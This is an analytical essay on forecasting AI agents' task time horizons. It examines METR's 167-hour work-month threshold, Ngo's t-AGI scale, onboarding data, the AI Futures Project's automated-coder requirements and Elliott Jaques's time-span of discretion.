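OpenAI has set a date of March 2028 for its next level, the automated researcher, but has not stated a task duration. Extending the trend from 24 hours in September 2026 to that date gives a horizon of about 150 hours, a little under one work-month, if the horizon doubles every 207 days. If it doubles every four months, the result is about 540 hours, a little over three work-months.

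## The work-month: METR's 167 hours

METR has used a month of 167 working hours as the target of its forecasts since March 2025. Its case for that duration draws partly on an essay about defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

### Ngo's ladder from one second to one year

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) proposed grading AI systems by comparing them with people who have limited time, rather than treating AGI as something a system either is or isn't. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The time limit applies only to the experts.

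| Experts' time | Examples of what the system has to do better |
|---|---|
| One second | Answer trivia, recognise objects, spot ungrammatical sentences |
| One minute | Answer questions about a short text, do simple computer tasks |
| One hour | Sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients, give legal opinions |
| One day | Write insightful essays, negotiate business deals, develop new apps, run scientific experiments |
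| One month | Found a startup, supervise large projects, write an operating system, become proficient in a new field, make scientific discoveries |
| One year | Basically everything |

The ladder stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can nearly always split longer projects into parts.

He grades by time because he thinks staying coherent over a long piece of work is very hard. People still struggle with it, even though evolution presumably favoured those who were good at it. Language models have an extra difficulty because the longer they work, the less their situation resembles anything in their training data. Training them on long tasks also takes more computing power, and each attempt takes longer, so developers can collect fewer examples.

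These difficulties all grow with the length of the task, and none starts at one month. Ngo describes his scale as a continuous spectrum. It includes one month, like one hour and one day, because people already measure time in those units.

When asked for dates in the comments, Ngo guessed that t would start at one second in 2023 and grow tenfold every year and a half, a rate he called a very rough ballpark. At that rate, t would reach 167 hours, or about 600,000 seconds, around the start of 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, expected growth to speed up instead, partly because a system that is very good at half-hour tasks should need only a little more training to manage much longer ones. If Kokotajlo is right, systems have to overcome the problem of coherence only once, rather than again at each duration, and month-long tasks would follow soon after much shorter ones.

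### A long book and a new kind of lidar

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the length of a task is less informative than what the person does during it. He had once spent a month or two on the early design of a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser, and built up a set of concepts that existed nowhere else. Afterwards, if someone suggested a weaker laser, he could immediately list the consequences for the whole design, but only because he had already developed those concepts.

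Ngo replied that his scale already covers this, because a month of original lidar design is a month-long task and so requires a one-month AGI. Testing a system on questions an expert has just spent a month studying would be an unfair comparison.

Byrnes then compared two month-long tasks. He thought AI might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, but that language models couldn't do a month of original lidar design until someone found new algorithms. Ngo accepted that his scale predicts month-long tasks will become possible closer together than one would otherwise expect, though not all at once. But he disputed the example. He thought AI might soon write a passable summary, but would take much longer to beat what a typical expert could write in a month, because that expert would explore the book's ideas in much the way Byrnes explored his lidar design.

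This is a good reply about the book, but it makes the month measure how good the result has to be as well as how long someone has to keep working. Most of METR's tasks have a fixed pass mark, so a very good solution counts the same as an adequate one.

METR also excludes the kind of long task that Byrnes expected to be easy, because it counts only connected stretches of work. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it treats searching an enormous text the same way. A book summary that can be divided among helpers would therefore not count as a month of work. The remaining tasks are more alike than Byrnes's pair, which helps Ngo's prediction.

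Later results still support Byrnes's view that the type of work matters. In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument surely takes much less than a month, and agents had long since mastered software tasks of that length. But neither result supports Byrnes's stronger claim that language models will never do a month of original design, since a failure in 2026 doesn't show what later models can do.

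### METR's first reason: startups and discoveries

Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing one month. The first is that a one-month AGI, as Ngo defines it, would necessarily outperform people at valuable work such as writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. They wanted to forecast when AI could produce large economic value or do catastrophic harm, and these abilities would plausibly be enough for either.

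A one-month AGI would not necessarily beat human experts at founding startups, writing operating systems or making discoveries. It only has to win at most tasks, so it could lose at founding startups and still qualify. The human competitor is also limited to one month. An expert with a month to write an operating system will produce a poor one, so a system could beat that expert without writing an operating system anyone would use. The same applies to startups and discoveries, which usually take far more than 167 hours of one person's time.

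The argument also needs a link between Ngo's definition and METR's measurements. Kwa and colleagues say in a footnote that they forecast a one-month horizon on software tasks, not a one-month AGI. They add that AI abilities in different areas have tended to rise together, so a system with that horizon may be quite capable in general. That is a reasonable guess, but a system could still reach the threshold without being able to found startups or make discoveries.

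One apparent gap between the two measures is smaller than it looks. Ngo's system has to beat most experts, whereas METR's has to succeed only half the time. But people don't always succeed either. A task's baseline time is roughly the median duration of the successful attempts, so about half of those took longer. If a share s of all attempts succeed eventually, then

chance that a person succeeds within the baseline time ≈ s / 2

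This can't exceed 50%, and it is under 25% on METR's longer tasks, where s is often below one half. An agent that succeeds half the time therefore does at least as well as a typical contractor who has to stop at the baseline time. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about an hour and a half for the contractors, who could spend up to eight hours on a task. They consider that figure artificially low because of the pay scheme.

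The gap in messiness is much larger. The researchers scored their tasks on 16 features that make real work harder, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have nine to 15. Each additional feature lowered agents' success rates by about eight percentage points.

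If an agent succeeds at half of METR's 167-hour tasks, and those tasks are of average messiness, a 167-hour research paper with nine of the features would be about six points messier. By the same rule, the agent's success rate would fall by 47 percentage points, to 3%. The rule is a rough linear fit to much less messy tasks, so the 3% is not a prediction. But it does show that a 50% success rate on tidy tasks implies little about the discoveries on Ngo's list.

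Messiness may delay agents' progress without stopping it. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. If the same holds for longer tasks, agents would be able to do Ngo's examples some time after they reach 167 hours on METR's tasks.

Kwa and colleagues conclude only that they can't rule out that a system capable of month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, would transform society. This is a good reason to watch for such a system, but not to choose a month as the threshold over two weeks or three months. They also expect AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would be an important change well before 167 hours.

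### METR's second reason: learning the job

The second reason, Kwa and colleagues argue, is that new hires begin to finish their onboarding and create value after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon could acquire context as an employee does. It could then do work that depends on knowing the organisation, as well as self-contained tasks that suit an outsider.

If this is right, agents become useful for a new kind of work at about 167 hours. The argument assumes that new hires take about a month to learn a job, that the time horizon measures an agent's ability to learn one, and that the agent can use what it has learned.

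The evidence for a one-month threshold is weak. Kwa and colleagues rely on *How to Optimize Onboarding*, a 2019 magazine article from SHRM, a professional body for human-resources staff. They quote it as saying onboarding takes "from a few weeks to more than a year", and add that employees often start creating value midway through. The midpoint is 60 working hours for a three-week onboarding and 1,000 for a year-long one. At a doubling time of 207 days, a time horizon takes more than two years to grow from 60 hours to 1,000.

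APQC, which compares business practices, found that the median organisation takes about 35 days to make a new hire productive, according to HR Executive's *5 ways to strengthen your onboarding and boost ‘time-to-productivity’*. How many working hours that is depends on whether these are calendar days or working days.

| Organisations | Days to productivity | Hours, if calendar days | Hours, if working days |
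|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter | 25 or fewer | 143 or fewer | 200 or fewer |
| Median | 35 | 200 | 280 |
| Slowest quarter | 50 or more | 286 or more | 400 or more |

METR's 167 hours is a little below the median on the calendar reading. On the other reading, even many of the fastest organisations take longer than 167 hours. The difference matters little for forecasts, because growing from 167 hours to 280 takes five months if the time horizon doubles every 207 days. However, these figures describe whole organisations, while METR's argument is about software engineers and researchers, who may have more to learn than most new hires.

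Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. APQC's *From Day One to Year Two* (2025) reports that employees with ideal onboarding become fully productive within a month, far faster than their peers. A month would then be the best case for full productivity, though employees can be of some use much earlier. Experts cited in Maurer's *New Hire Integration* (2024) recommend that onboarding last at least a year, but this is advice on how long employers should support new staff, who may be doing valuable work for most of that year.

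Together, these sources make it plausible that an average new hire takes a month to become useful. The process they describe is gradual and varies a great deal between employers.

### Whether the horizon measures learning

A new hire becomes useful by finding out things nobody has written down, such as why the team abandoned an earlier design or whose approval a change needs. METR's tasks are self-contained, so an agent could complete a 167-hour task without learning anything about an organisation.

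METR's tasks do require some learning. In recordings of 50 human attempts, Kwa and colleagues found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a particular network connection. But AI models usually know this information already. On the problems from METR's own code repository, three models from 2024 knew the tools that the human contractors had to look up, but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. The easiest problem for the maintainers, adding simple comments to ten files, took them under five minutes, and the models failed at it in about 30 attempts.

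Longer tasks would test learning better, even if they were self-contained. Someone who debugs a complex system for a month has to remember what they have tried and why it failed, so an agent that can do this has learned a lot about that system. But this wouldn't show that the agent can learn from colleagues. According to METR's January 2026 note, most work that takes people months requires collaboration, and METR has no tasks in which the agent goes back and forth with a person.

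The same note explains that this makes very long horizons ambiguous. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project if it got the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR's tasks can't show which is true. The same ambiguity applies to a one-month horizon, because a new hire who got no feedback for the first month would probably learn much less.

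Employees spend a month learning a job and then use what they learned for years. An agent that starts every task afresh would have to repeat that month of learning each time, though it might need only days, since agents usually work faster than people. Byrnes thinks knowledge that training builds into a model can do things that notes given to the model can't. For example, he said no amount of reading material would turn GPT-2 into its much more capable successor, GPT-3. If he is right, an agent could read everything a new hire reads in a month and still not understand the job as well. But if notes are enough, agents could have an advantage over people, because a company could copy one agent's notes to a thousand others.

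Ngo's examples also suggest that the month has no special role. His one-hour system has to learn the rules of new games, his one-day system has to become proficient with new software, and his one-month system has to become proficient in a new field. People acquire context on tasks of any length, and longer tasks only let them acquire more.

### What a month is worth to an insider

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its repository. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 167 hours would take a maintainer 9 to 33 hours. An agent that reached the work-month threshold would be doing what an experienced employee does in one to four days.

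That would be a dramatic discount, but it rests on only four fixes.

| Fix | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Change to a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min |
| Half of a two-part request | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

The statistical method gives the lowest ratio, but the contractor's work on it scored only 0.25 out of 1, meaning it still needed changes before anyone could use it. Finishing the job would have raised the ratio. The two-part request is also an imperfect comparison, because the contractor worked on a slightly different version.

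The ratios vary by a factor of more than three, whereas the extra time is always between 64 and 93 minutes. Contractors may therefore have needed a roughly fixed amount of time to learn their way around, whatever the size of the fix. The only good test is the 20-minute fix, since the others all took the maintainers five minutes. It should have taken the contractor 324 minutes if newcomers always took about 16 times as long, the average for the five-minute fixes, or 96 minutes if they needed a fixed 76 minutes of learning. It took 113, and even with time added to finish the work, a fixed learning time looks like the better guess.

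A month-long project would require much more than 76 minutes of learning, but probably less than 17 months. The next table compares the two assumptions. Its last column assumes that horizons double every 207 days, and shows how much later an agent would reach a task that takes an insider 167 hours than one that takes a newcomer 167 hours.

| Assumption about the newcomer | Insider's work in a 167-hour newcomer task | Newcomer's time for a 167-hour insider task | Delay |
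|---|---|---|---|
| 18 times slower | 9 hours | 3,006 hours | 28 months |
| 5 times slower | 33 hours | 835 hours | 16 months |
| Needs 80 hours to learn the project | 87 hours | 247 hours | 4 months |
| Needs 167 hours to learn the project | None | 334 hours | 7 months |

The last row applies METR's onboarding argument to its own threshold. If learning the job takes the whole month, an agent with a 167-hour horizon has no time left to use what it has learned. To learn the job and then do a week's work, it would need a horizon of 207 hours, which adds only about two months at the same rate. So 167 hours is the shortest horizon at which METR's argument could begin to apply, and an agent would need a longer one to do an insider's work.

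A comparison on a longer task would show which assumption is closer. One of METR's fixes took a maintainer nearly four hours, but there is no contractor time to compare it with.

### Forecasts for 167 hours

The forecast itself is simple to reproduce. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes. Getting from there to 167 hours takes eight doublings, because

log₂(167 × 60 / 39) ≈ 8

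At 218 days per doubling, a rate that Kwa and colleagues use in an example, going from o1's measured horizon to 167 hours takes 4.8 years, which gives a date in autumn 2029. The date depends much more on the rate than on the starting point. It would be 4.8 years later if every doubling took twice as long, but only 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half the measured one.

The paper's introduction gives a range of late 2028 to early 2031 for reaching the 167-hour threshold, while its discussion gives an 80% confidence interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030, with a central estimate of mid-2029. The researchers calculated these dates by randomly altering their data thousands of times and extending the trend each time. The ranges therefore don't account for the trend changing or for real work differing from the tasks tested, which the researchers consider the larger uncertainties. Using only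 models from 2024 and 2025, they got much earlier dates, mostly in 2027 and possibly as early as late 2026, but they had little confidence in this estimate because it relied on only seven models.

In January 2026, METR's note restated the forecast as 2030. Its author called this date and the long-run doubling time the paper's most important numbers, and thought the paper had done well on both. But 2030 already looked late. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, just over five doublings short of 167 hours. At the long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months, agents would reach 167 hours in the second half of 2028.

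The November 2026 measurements point to an even earlier date. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work-week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A work-month is about two doublings longer than a work-week. The last two rows of the table count from September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

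| Basis of the forecast | Date for 167 hours at 50% success |
|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, introduction | Late 2028 to early 2031 |
| Kwa and colleagues, discussion | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2024–2025 models only | Mostly 2027 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2030 |
| 40 hours in September 2026, doubling every 207 days | November 2027 |
| 40 hours in September 2026, doubling every 3.6 months | April 2027 |

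So far, the forecast that the researchers trusted least has done best.

Counting doublings of the time horizon assumes that each one is about equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

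Some of the fast growth in horizons in 2024 came from this easy stretch. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of six minutes for Claude 3 Opus, released in March, and 29 minutes for the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October. But horizons have kept growing quickly since agents moved past that stretch, so it can't explain the whole trend. It is unknown whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate between 40 and 167 hours, because the longest tasks in the original study took people around 30 hours.

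A forecast of when agents will reach 167 hours on METR's tasks could be accurate and still be far too early for real work. Naam found that the 80% horizon on tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's measurements predict. If that continues, the gap between horizons on METR's tasks and on real work will have widened by the time agents reach 167 hours on the benchmark.

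Checking that agents have reached the work-month threshold will also be expensive. The 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the original study would be enough for only 15 attempts at month-long tasks. At the salary Kwa and colleagues use for a Google engineer, each attempt would cost about $24,000, and many would fail. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks in METR's November update already have estimated lengths, and month-long tasks will probably need estimates too. If those estimates were off by a factor of two, the date when agents reach the threshold would move by one doubling time, or between 3.6 and seven months.

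## A year or more: the AI Futures Project's automated coder

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over all the coding at a company that develops AI. It expects progress to be much faster after that, as in *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, explained on AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the forecast has two main parts. One extends the trend in time horizons, and the other estimates the horizon a system needs to do all the coding. The forecast date is when the trend reaches that horizon.

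Unlike Anthropic's checkpoint, this threshold doesn't trigger any new duty. The group uses the year-long horizon only to estimate when AI will automate coding. It defines that milestone by what a company could do without its programmers, so no one would have to measure the horizon to know that AI had reached it.

### The superhuman coder and the automated coder

The group's first milestone was the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as a system that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for each of its research engineers. Each agent must also finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include running experiments but not choosing them.

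The automated coder became the headline milestone in December 2025 and is less demanding than the one it replaced. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as a system that would let a present-day company whose coders have no AI remove all of those coders and still progress as fast. Both milestones limit the system to 5% of the company's computing power, but the automated coder only has to match the existing workforce, while the earlier milestone required matching one 30 times larger and 30 times faster.

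Lifland said on AXRP that human coders could still be useful after that point. In practice programmers use AI, so a company that dismissed them might lose something even though the AI could match programmers working without AI.

### Six weeks, ten years or 125 years

The group states its requirement as an 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is usually about five times as long, so an 80% horizon of one year corresponds to a 50% horizon of about five years.

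| Forecaster | Milestone | Required 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 1.5 months |
| Eli Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 10 years |
| Eli Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | 125 years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | Automated coder | 3 years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | 1 year |

Lifland thought a system that could fairly consistently do six-month real-world tasks should be able to automate large coding projects, and that less than a week was highly unlikely to be enough. He converted six months of real work into ten years on METR's tasks, a factor of 20, because METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback, and its times come from people who are not the best in the field and don't know the codebase. He added that familiarity with the codebase should matter less on longer tasks, since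 people have time to learn the project.

Jurkovic began with METR's contractors, whose own time horizon was only about 90 minutes. If people score that low, AI might not need a very long horizon to beat them at many coding tasks. He considered ten years a sensible upper bound, and thought a one-month horizon would probably let AI automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues.

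That is a weaker achievement than the superhuman coder. The 90-minute figure is also artificially low because of METR's pay scheme. By May 2026 the longest 80% horizon was about twice that, and OpenAI's researchers still intervened on many tasks of four to eight hours.

Lifland chose 80% partly for convenience, because METR publishes 80% horizons. He thought a system as well-rounded as the best people would need a success rate somewhat below 50%, because METR's baseline times come only from successful attempts. Current AI is less well-rounded. If it succeeds at 40% of tasks within a human's time and cost, giving it ten times as long might raise that only to 45 or 50%, so the required rate might have to be above 90%. He settled on a lower rate because he expected later systems to be more well-rounded.

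Both forecasters gave very wide 80% intervals, Lifland's from one month to 1,200 years and Jurkovic's from 16 hours to two years. Each median is the geometric mean of the interval's endpoints, so it depends heavily on how extreme a value the forecaster was willing to consider.

Lifland gave more weight to a second method, which treats the horizon as only one of several gaps. It begins with month-long software projects that have clear instructions and tests, then adds time for other difficulties, measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

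| What the system still has to manage | Lifland's median |
|---|---|
| Much larger codebases | 3 months |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 6 months |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 months |
| The exact work of AI companies | 1.7 months |
| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 months |
| Working 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents | 6.9 months |

The last row matters mainly for the superhuman coder. The other rows add up to about a year and a half after the work-month threshold. This method makes the forecasters' disagreements easier to see than a single ten-year requirement does, because that requirement combines the length of real projects with everything METR's tasks leave out.

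The 125-year figure makes sense only as a conversion of that kind, because no programmer works for 250,000 hours and so nobody could be timed on such a task. Lifland had required a horizon 12.5 times as long as before, even though the milestone was easier to reach.

### What Kokotajlo's cut does to the date

Kokotajlo, who leads the group, lowered his requirement from three years to one after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Lowering it is reasonable if a model turns out to be more useful than expected from its measured horizon. But changing the requirement can also make the forecast earlier without any change in the trend.

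Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. How long that takes depends on whether the doublings speed up. The next table starts from an 80% horizon of eight hours in September 2026, a fifth of the reported 50% horizon of 40 hours. In its last column, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic used that 10% in their 2025 model and put the probability that doublings would speed up at 40 to 45%.

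| Required 80% horizon | Every 207 days | Every 3.6 months | Speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | March 2031 | January 2029 | May 2028 |
| 3 years | February 2032 | July 2029 | July 2028 |
| 10 years | January 2033 | January 2030 | October 2028 |
| 125 years | February 2035 | February 2031 | January 2029 |
| Infinite | Never | Never | September 2029 |

Kokotajlo's cut brings the date forward by 11 months at the slow rate, by six months at the fast rate, and by little more than two months if growth speeds up. Even the wait between reaching a one-year threshold and a 125-year threshold shrinks from almost four years at the slow rate to eight months if growth speeds up.

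The horizon becomes infinite in the last column because the doublings get short enough to add up to a finite total:

3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … = 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

These dates show how much the requirement matters and are not the group's forecasts. Its model measures progress in effective compute, not calendar time. Lifland expects investment and hiring to slow within a few years if AI has not automated much by then, which would make doublings take longer. Automating AI research would make them faster.

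### The argument for an infinite horizon

Lifland and Kokotajlo expect horizon growth to speed up because they think AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Kokotajlo interprets a horizon of X to mean that an employer should use AI for coding tasks much shorter than X and people for tasks much longer than X. If AI is better at every length, the horizon is infinite. A horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite, so the AI Futures Project concludes that the trend "must shoot to infinity in finite time", either gradually or in a sudden jump.

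A comment under *METR: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, apparently by Kokotajlo, makes the same point with an example. If AI could do almost any task that takes a professional ten years, then at a constant doubling time it would need four more doublings to do 160-year tasks, yet it is hard to see what it would still have to learn. Lifland thinks going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. Planning well and noticing mistakes help with every part of a long project, whereas short tasks call for many unrelated skills. He said on AXRP that he has had trouble making this intuition rigorous.

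Kokotajlo also has a simple model, which a reader restated in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog. A person's performance after working for t hours is h₀ + h·t, and an AI's is a₀ + a·t. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, so a₀ is larger than h₀, but it improves more slowly as it works, so a is smaller than h. The person catches up after

t = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

Suppose the AI starts ten points ahead and the person gains one point an hour. If the AI gains 0.9 points an hour, the person catches up after 100 hours. If it gains 0.99, the person needs 1,000 hours. If it gains a full point an hour, the person never catches up, although the AI has improved only slightly.

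The reader, a physicist, doubted that performance rises in a straight line. Studies that give AI more computing power per problem tend to find that each increase helps less than the last, and that beyond some point more doesn't help. People's performance probably levels off too. He argued that because an AI is a finite system, its horizon must always be finite, though it may pass 1,000 years and keep growing. Chess programs are far better than any grandmaster, yet they can't solve puzzles of unlimited length.

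This objection partly depends on how the horizon is defined. Kokotajlo compares AI with people, so a chess program that beats everyone at puzzles of every length has an infinite horizon even if it fails some puzzles. METR considers only whether the AI succeeds, and Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in a footnote that an infinite horizon might therefore never occur under METR's definition. People also succeed less often at longer tasks, so an AI could beat them at every length while still failing most of the longest tasks.

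Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave an example in which the two definitions give different results. If only one person in 10,000 can do a kind of task, and needs an hour, an AI that succeeds at 30% of such tasks is better than nearly everyone, but METR's method would still put its 50% horizon below an hour. Lifland prefers to assume that a person would always finish eventually, and to count the AI as successful only if it is at least as efficient as the person. That supports the argument for an infinite horizon, but the trend he extends comes from METR's measurements, which don't use his definition.

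The argument also leaves open when growth will speed up. Lifland expects success rates to fall less steeply with task length as AI gets better at long tasks, but he said in the same interview that this did not seem to be happening yet.

### What would a system that can work for months lack?

Benjamin Todd asked a similar question about shorter durations. If an AI can do tasks that take several months, he wrote, what skill does it lack that prevents it from doing tasks that take several years? He thought agents might become reliable enough to carry on indefinitely.

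One answer is that an agent could fail at a longer project without lacking any particular skill, because it has more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. Todd offered another when he considered why the trend might stop. Developers train agents by rewarding good results, but it is much harder to tell whether the result of a long, messy project is good. An agent trained on months of work with clear results might be poor at judging its own work when nothing else checks it.

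Some evidence supports the second answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, as of March 2026, the 50% horizon on one class of easily checked software tasks was between a month and several years. One such task was writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Claude did this almost entirely on its own. METR's figure for the best model at about that time was 12 hours.

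If Redwood Research is right, agents may already have passed a work-year on one kind of coding, at 50% success, but they have not replaced the programmers at AI companies. This supports Todd's suspicion that task length is not the only obstacle. It also means a one-year requirement is useful only if it specifies the kind of work, since an agent's horizon can be far longer on easily checked tasks than on the rest of the job.

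### Ceilings at one year and ten

Another way to avoid an infinite horizon is to argue that very long tasks don't matter. Richard Ngo ended his t-AGI scale at one year because people can usually split up anything longer. Todd similarly expected that AI able to do tasks of several weeks could complete a PhD thesis in pieces, with a little oversight.

Learning a profession takes longer than a year and can't be shared among several people, but for coding this is a weak objection. METR times people who already have their skills, so their training doesn't count towards the length of the task, and an AI model starts with much of the same knowledge. The objection is stronger for a project that requires someone to master a new field on the way. If that takes three years and the work itself takes one, the task is four years long, and whoever does the last year's work must have spent the first three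 learning.

The physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog put the upper limit for the threshold at ten years. A software engineer might work for 40 years and spend, generously, a quarter of that time writing software, so no one does more than about ten years of it. An AI that could do ten-year tasks at 80% reliability would therefore be superhuman, he reasoned. He suspected that even one-month tasks at 80% reliability might be enough.

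His ceiling is a sensible limit on what one person can do, but not on what a company's programmers can do together. It also assumes that an agent's horizon is the same on real work as on METR's tasks. Lifland's figure of 125 years is far longer than any career because he expects an agent with a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks to manage much less on real ones, so the two could agree about real work and still give very different numbers.

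Another reader thought Lifland's requirement was too high because METR ran most models with only basic supporting software. Better software could split a large project into parts and check each one, and an agent might build that software itself well before it could do the whole project unaided. The group replied that METR has since tried other set-ups and is more confident in its results, but that lowering the requirement a bit would be reasonable.

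### 2028 or 2050

How much the growth in horizons speeds up matters more than any of these ceilings. In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa agreed that there is a good argument for an eventually infinite horizon. But he pointed out that changing a single setting in the AI Futures Project's model, how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data to show which value is right.

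Small differences in this setting have large effects. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after three years. With a 5% reduction it takes six years, and with a 1% reduction it takes 30. Five or ten past doublings are too few to distinguish a 1% reduction from no reduction.

Lifland chose 10% in 2025 because it seemed roughly reasonable. For the newer model, he wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length were, without looking at what this implied for the setting, then chose a value that roughly fitted. He also gave some weight to past data. He now puts a 90% probability on growth speeding up when measured against effective compute. Filan suggested that someone with other intuitions could fit the past equally well and forecast 2045. Lifland replied that this problem is unavoidable until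 forecasters find a trend they can agree on.

A shorter requirement makes the forecast less sensitive to whether doubling is assumed to speed up. In the table of dates above, speeding up brings the one-year threshold forward by eight months compared with steady doubling every 3.6 months, but brings the 125-year threshold forward by 25 months. Kokotajlo's cut to the requirement therefore moved his date and also made it less dependent on an assumption that nobody can yet check.

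METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that the growth of horizons doesn't speed up, and that AI approaches full automation of AI research without ever reaching it, so the model needs no final threshold. In the AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, the automation curve for coding levels off above 100%, at 105% by default, so there is always some level of capability at which AI does all the coding. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 100 when f is 99%. A company's research could therefore become much faster before any system qualified as a full replacement for its staff.

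### Three years with a manager or without

Kwa also doubts that METR's tasks can show whether the AI would need a manager's usual feedback to do the job or could do it with none. That doubt applies to a three-year horizon as much as to a one-month one.

The automated coder seems to need only the ability to work with a manager, because it replaces the programmers while other people still choose the experiments and can say when the code isn't what they wanted. Kokotajlo's reading of the horizon is consistent with this, since a person hired for three years would normally have a manager.

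METR's tasks are closer to a job without a manager, since the agent gets its instructions at the start and then works alone. Few people could do three years of useful programming that way. An agent might therefore be ready to replace programmers well before it reached three years on tasks like METR's, which is a reason to set the requirement lower. But Lifland gives reasons to set it higher, such as vague instructions and unfamiliar codebases.

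Feedback also shortens the time the agent has to work without help. If a manager reviews the code every month, a three-year project contains 36 stretches of about 167 hours. The agent has to remember what it learned in earlier months, but it never works more than a month before someone can correct it.

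## Levels of human work by time-span: Elliott Jaques

Elliott Jaques (1917–2003), a psychoanalyst, graded jobs by how long a manager leaves someone to work on an assignment. He claimed that human work falls into separate layers, with boundaries at three months and at one, two, five, ten and twenty years. If he was right that people's work changes in kind at certain durations, it is more plausible that AI agents' work does too.

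### Pay disputes at the Glacier Metal Company

Jaques developed the idea at Glacier, a London manufacturer of metal parts, during a research project that ran from 1948 to 1965 under the company's chairman, Wilfred Brown. According to Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, Glacier kept having disputes about why some jobs paid more than others. It used job evaluation, in which an assessor typically gives each job points for skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions. The method worked well enough in normal times but tended to fail at critical moments.

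Jaques gave up on points and looked for a single quantity. He divided every job into a prescribed part, where a manager can check whether the employee followed instructions, and a discretionary part, where the employee has to use judgement. Laner and colleagues give the example of a foreman who sends a new worker to buy a wrench. The foreman can prescribe the size, the price and the route to the shop. If he can't specify the right wrench in a way anyone could check, he has to send someone more experienced or go himself.

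Nobody can measure discretion directly, so Jaques measured how long an employee exercises it before a manager reviews the result. He called this the time-span of discretion. His defenders Craddock and Koplowitz (2005) write in *Frequently Asked Questions* that he noticed soon afterwards that Glacier employees with the same time-span named similar amounts as fair pay, even if they were in different departments.

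### Measuring a role

To find a role's time-span, an analyst interviews the manager in charge of it and lists the tasks that the manager assigns. Each task must have an objective, a starting time and a target completion time. An example is training a set number of operators to a department's minimum standard within a year. "Sell our product and report every three months" doesn't qualify, because it has no objective for the salesperson to achieve. If an employee has several tasks at once, the role's time-span is the length of the longest one. Progress meetings during a task don't count as reviews.

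Managers often have no exact deadline in mind, so the analyst suggests times to narrow it down. *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations* (Worth and Brooks, 1983) reprints an example from Jaques in which an analyst asks a manager how long a designer could take. The manager laughs at ten years, says a few hours is impossible, and says a year is too long but perhaps six months. The analyst continues until the manager settles on the longest time he would allow.

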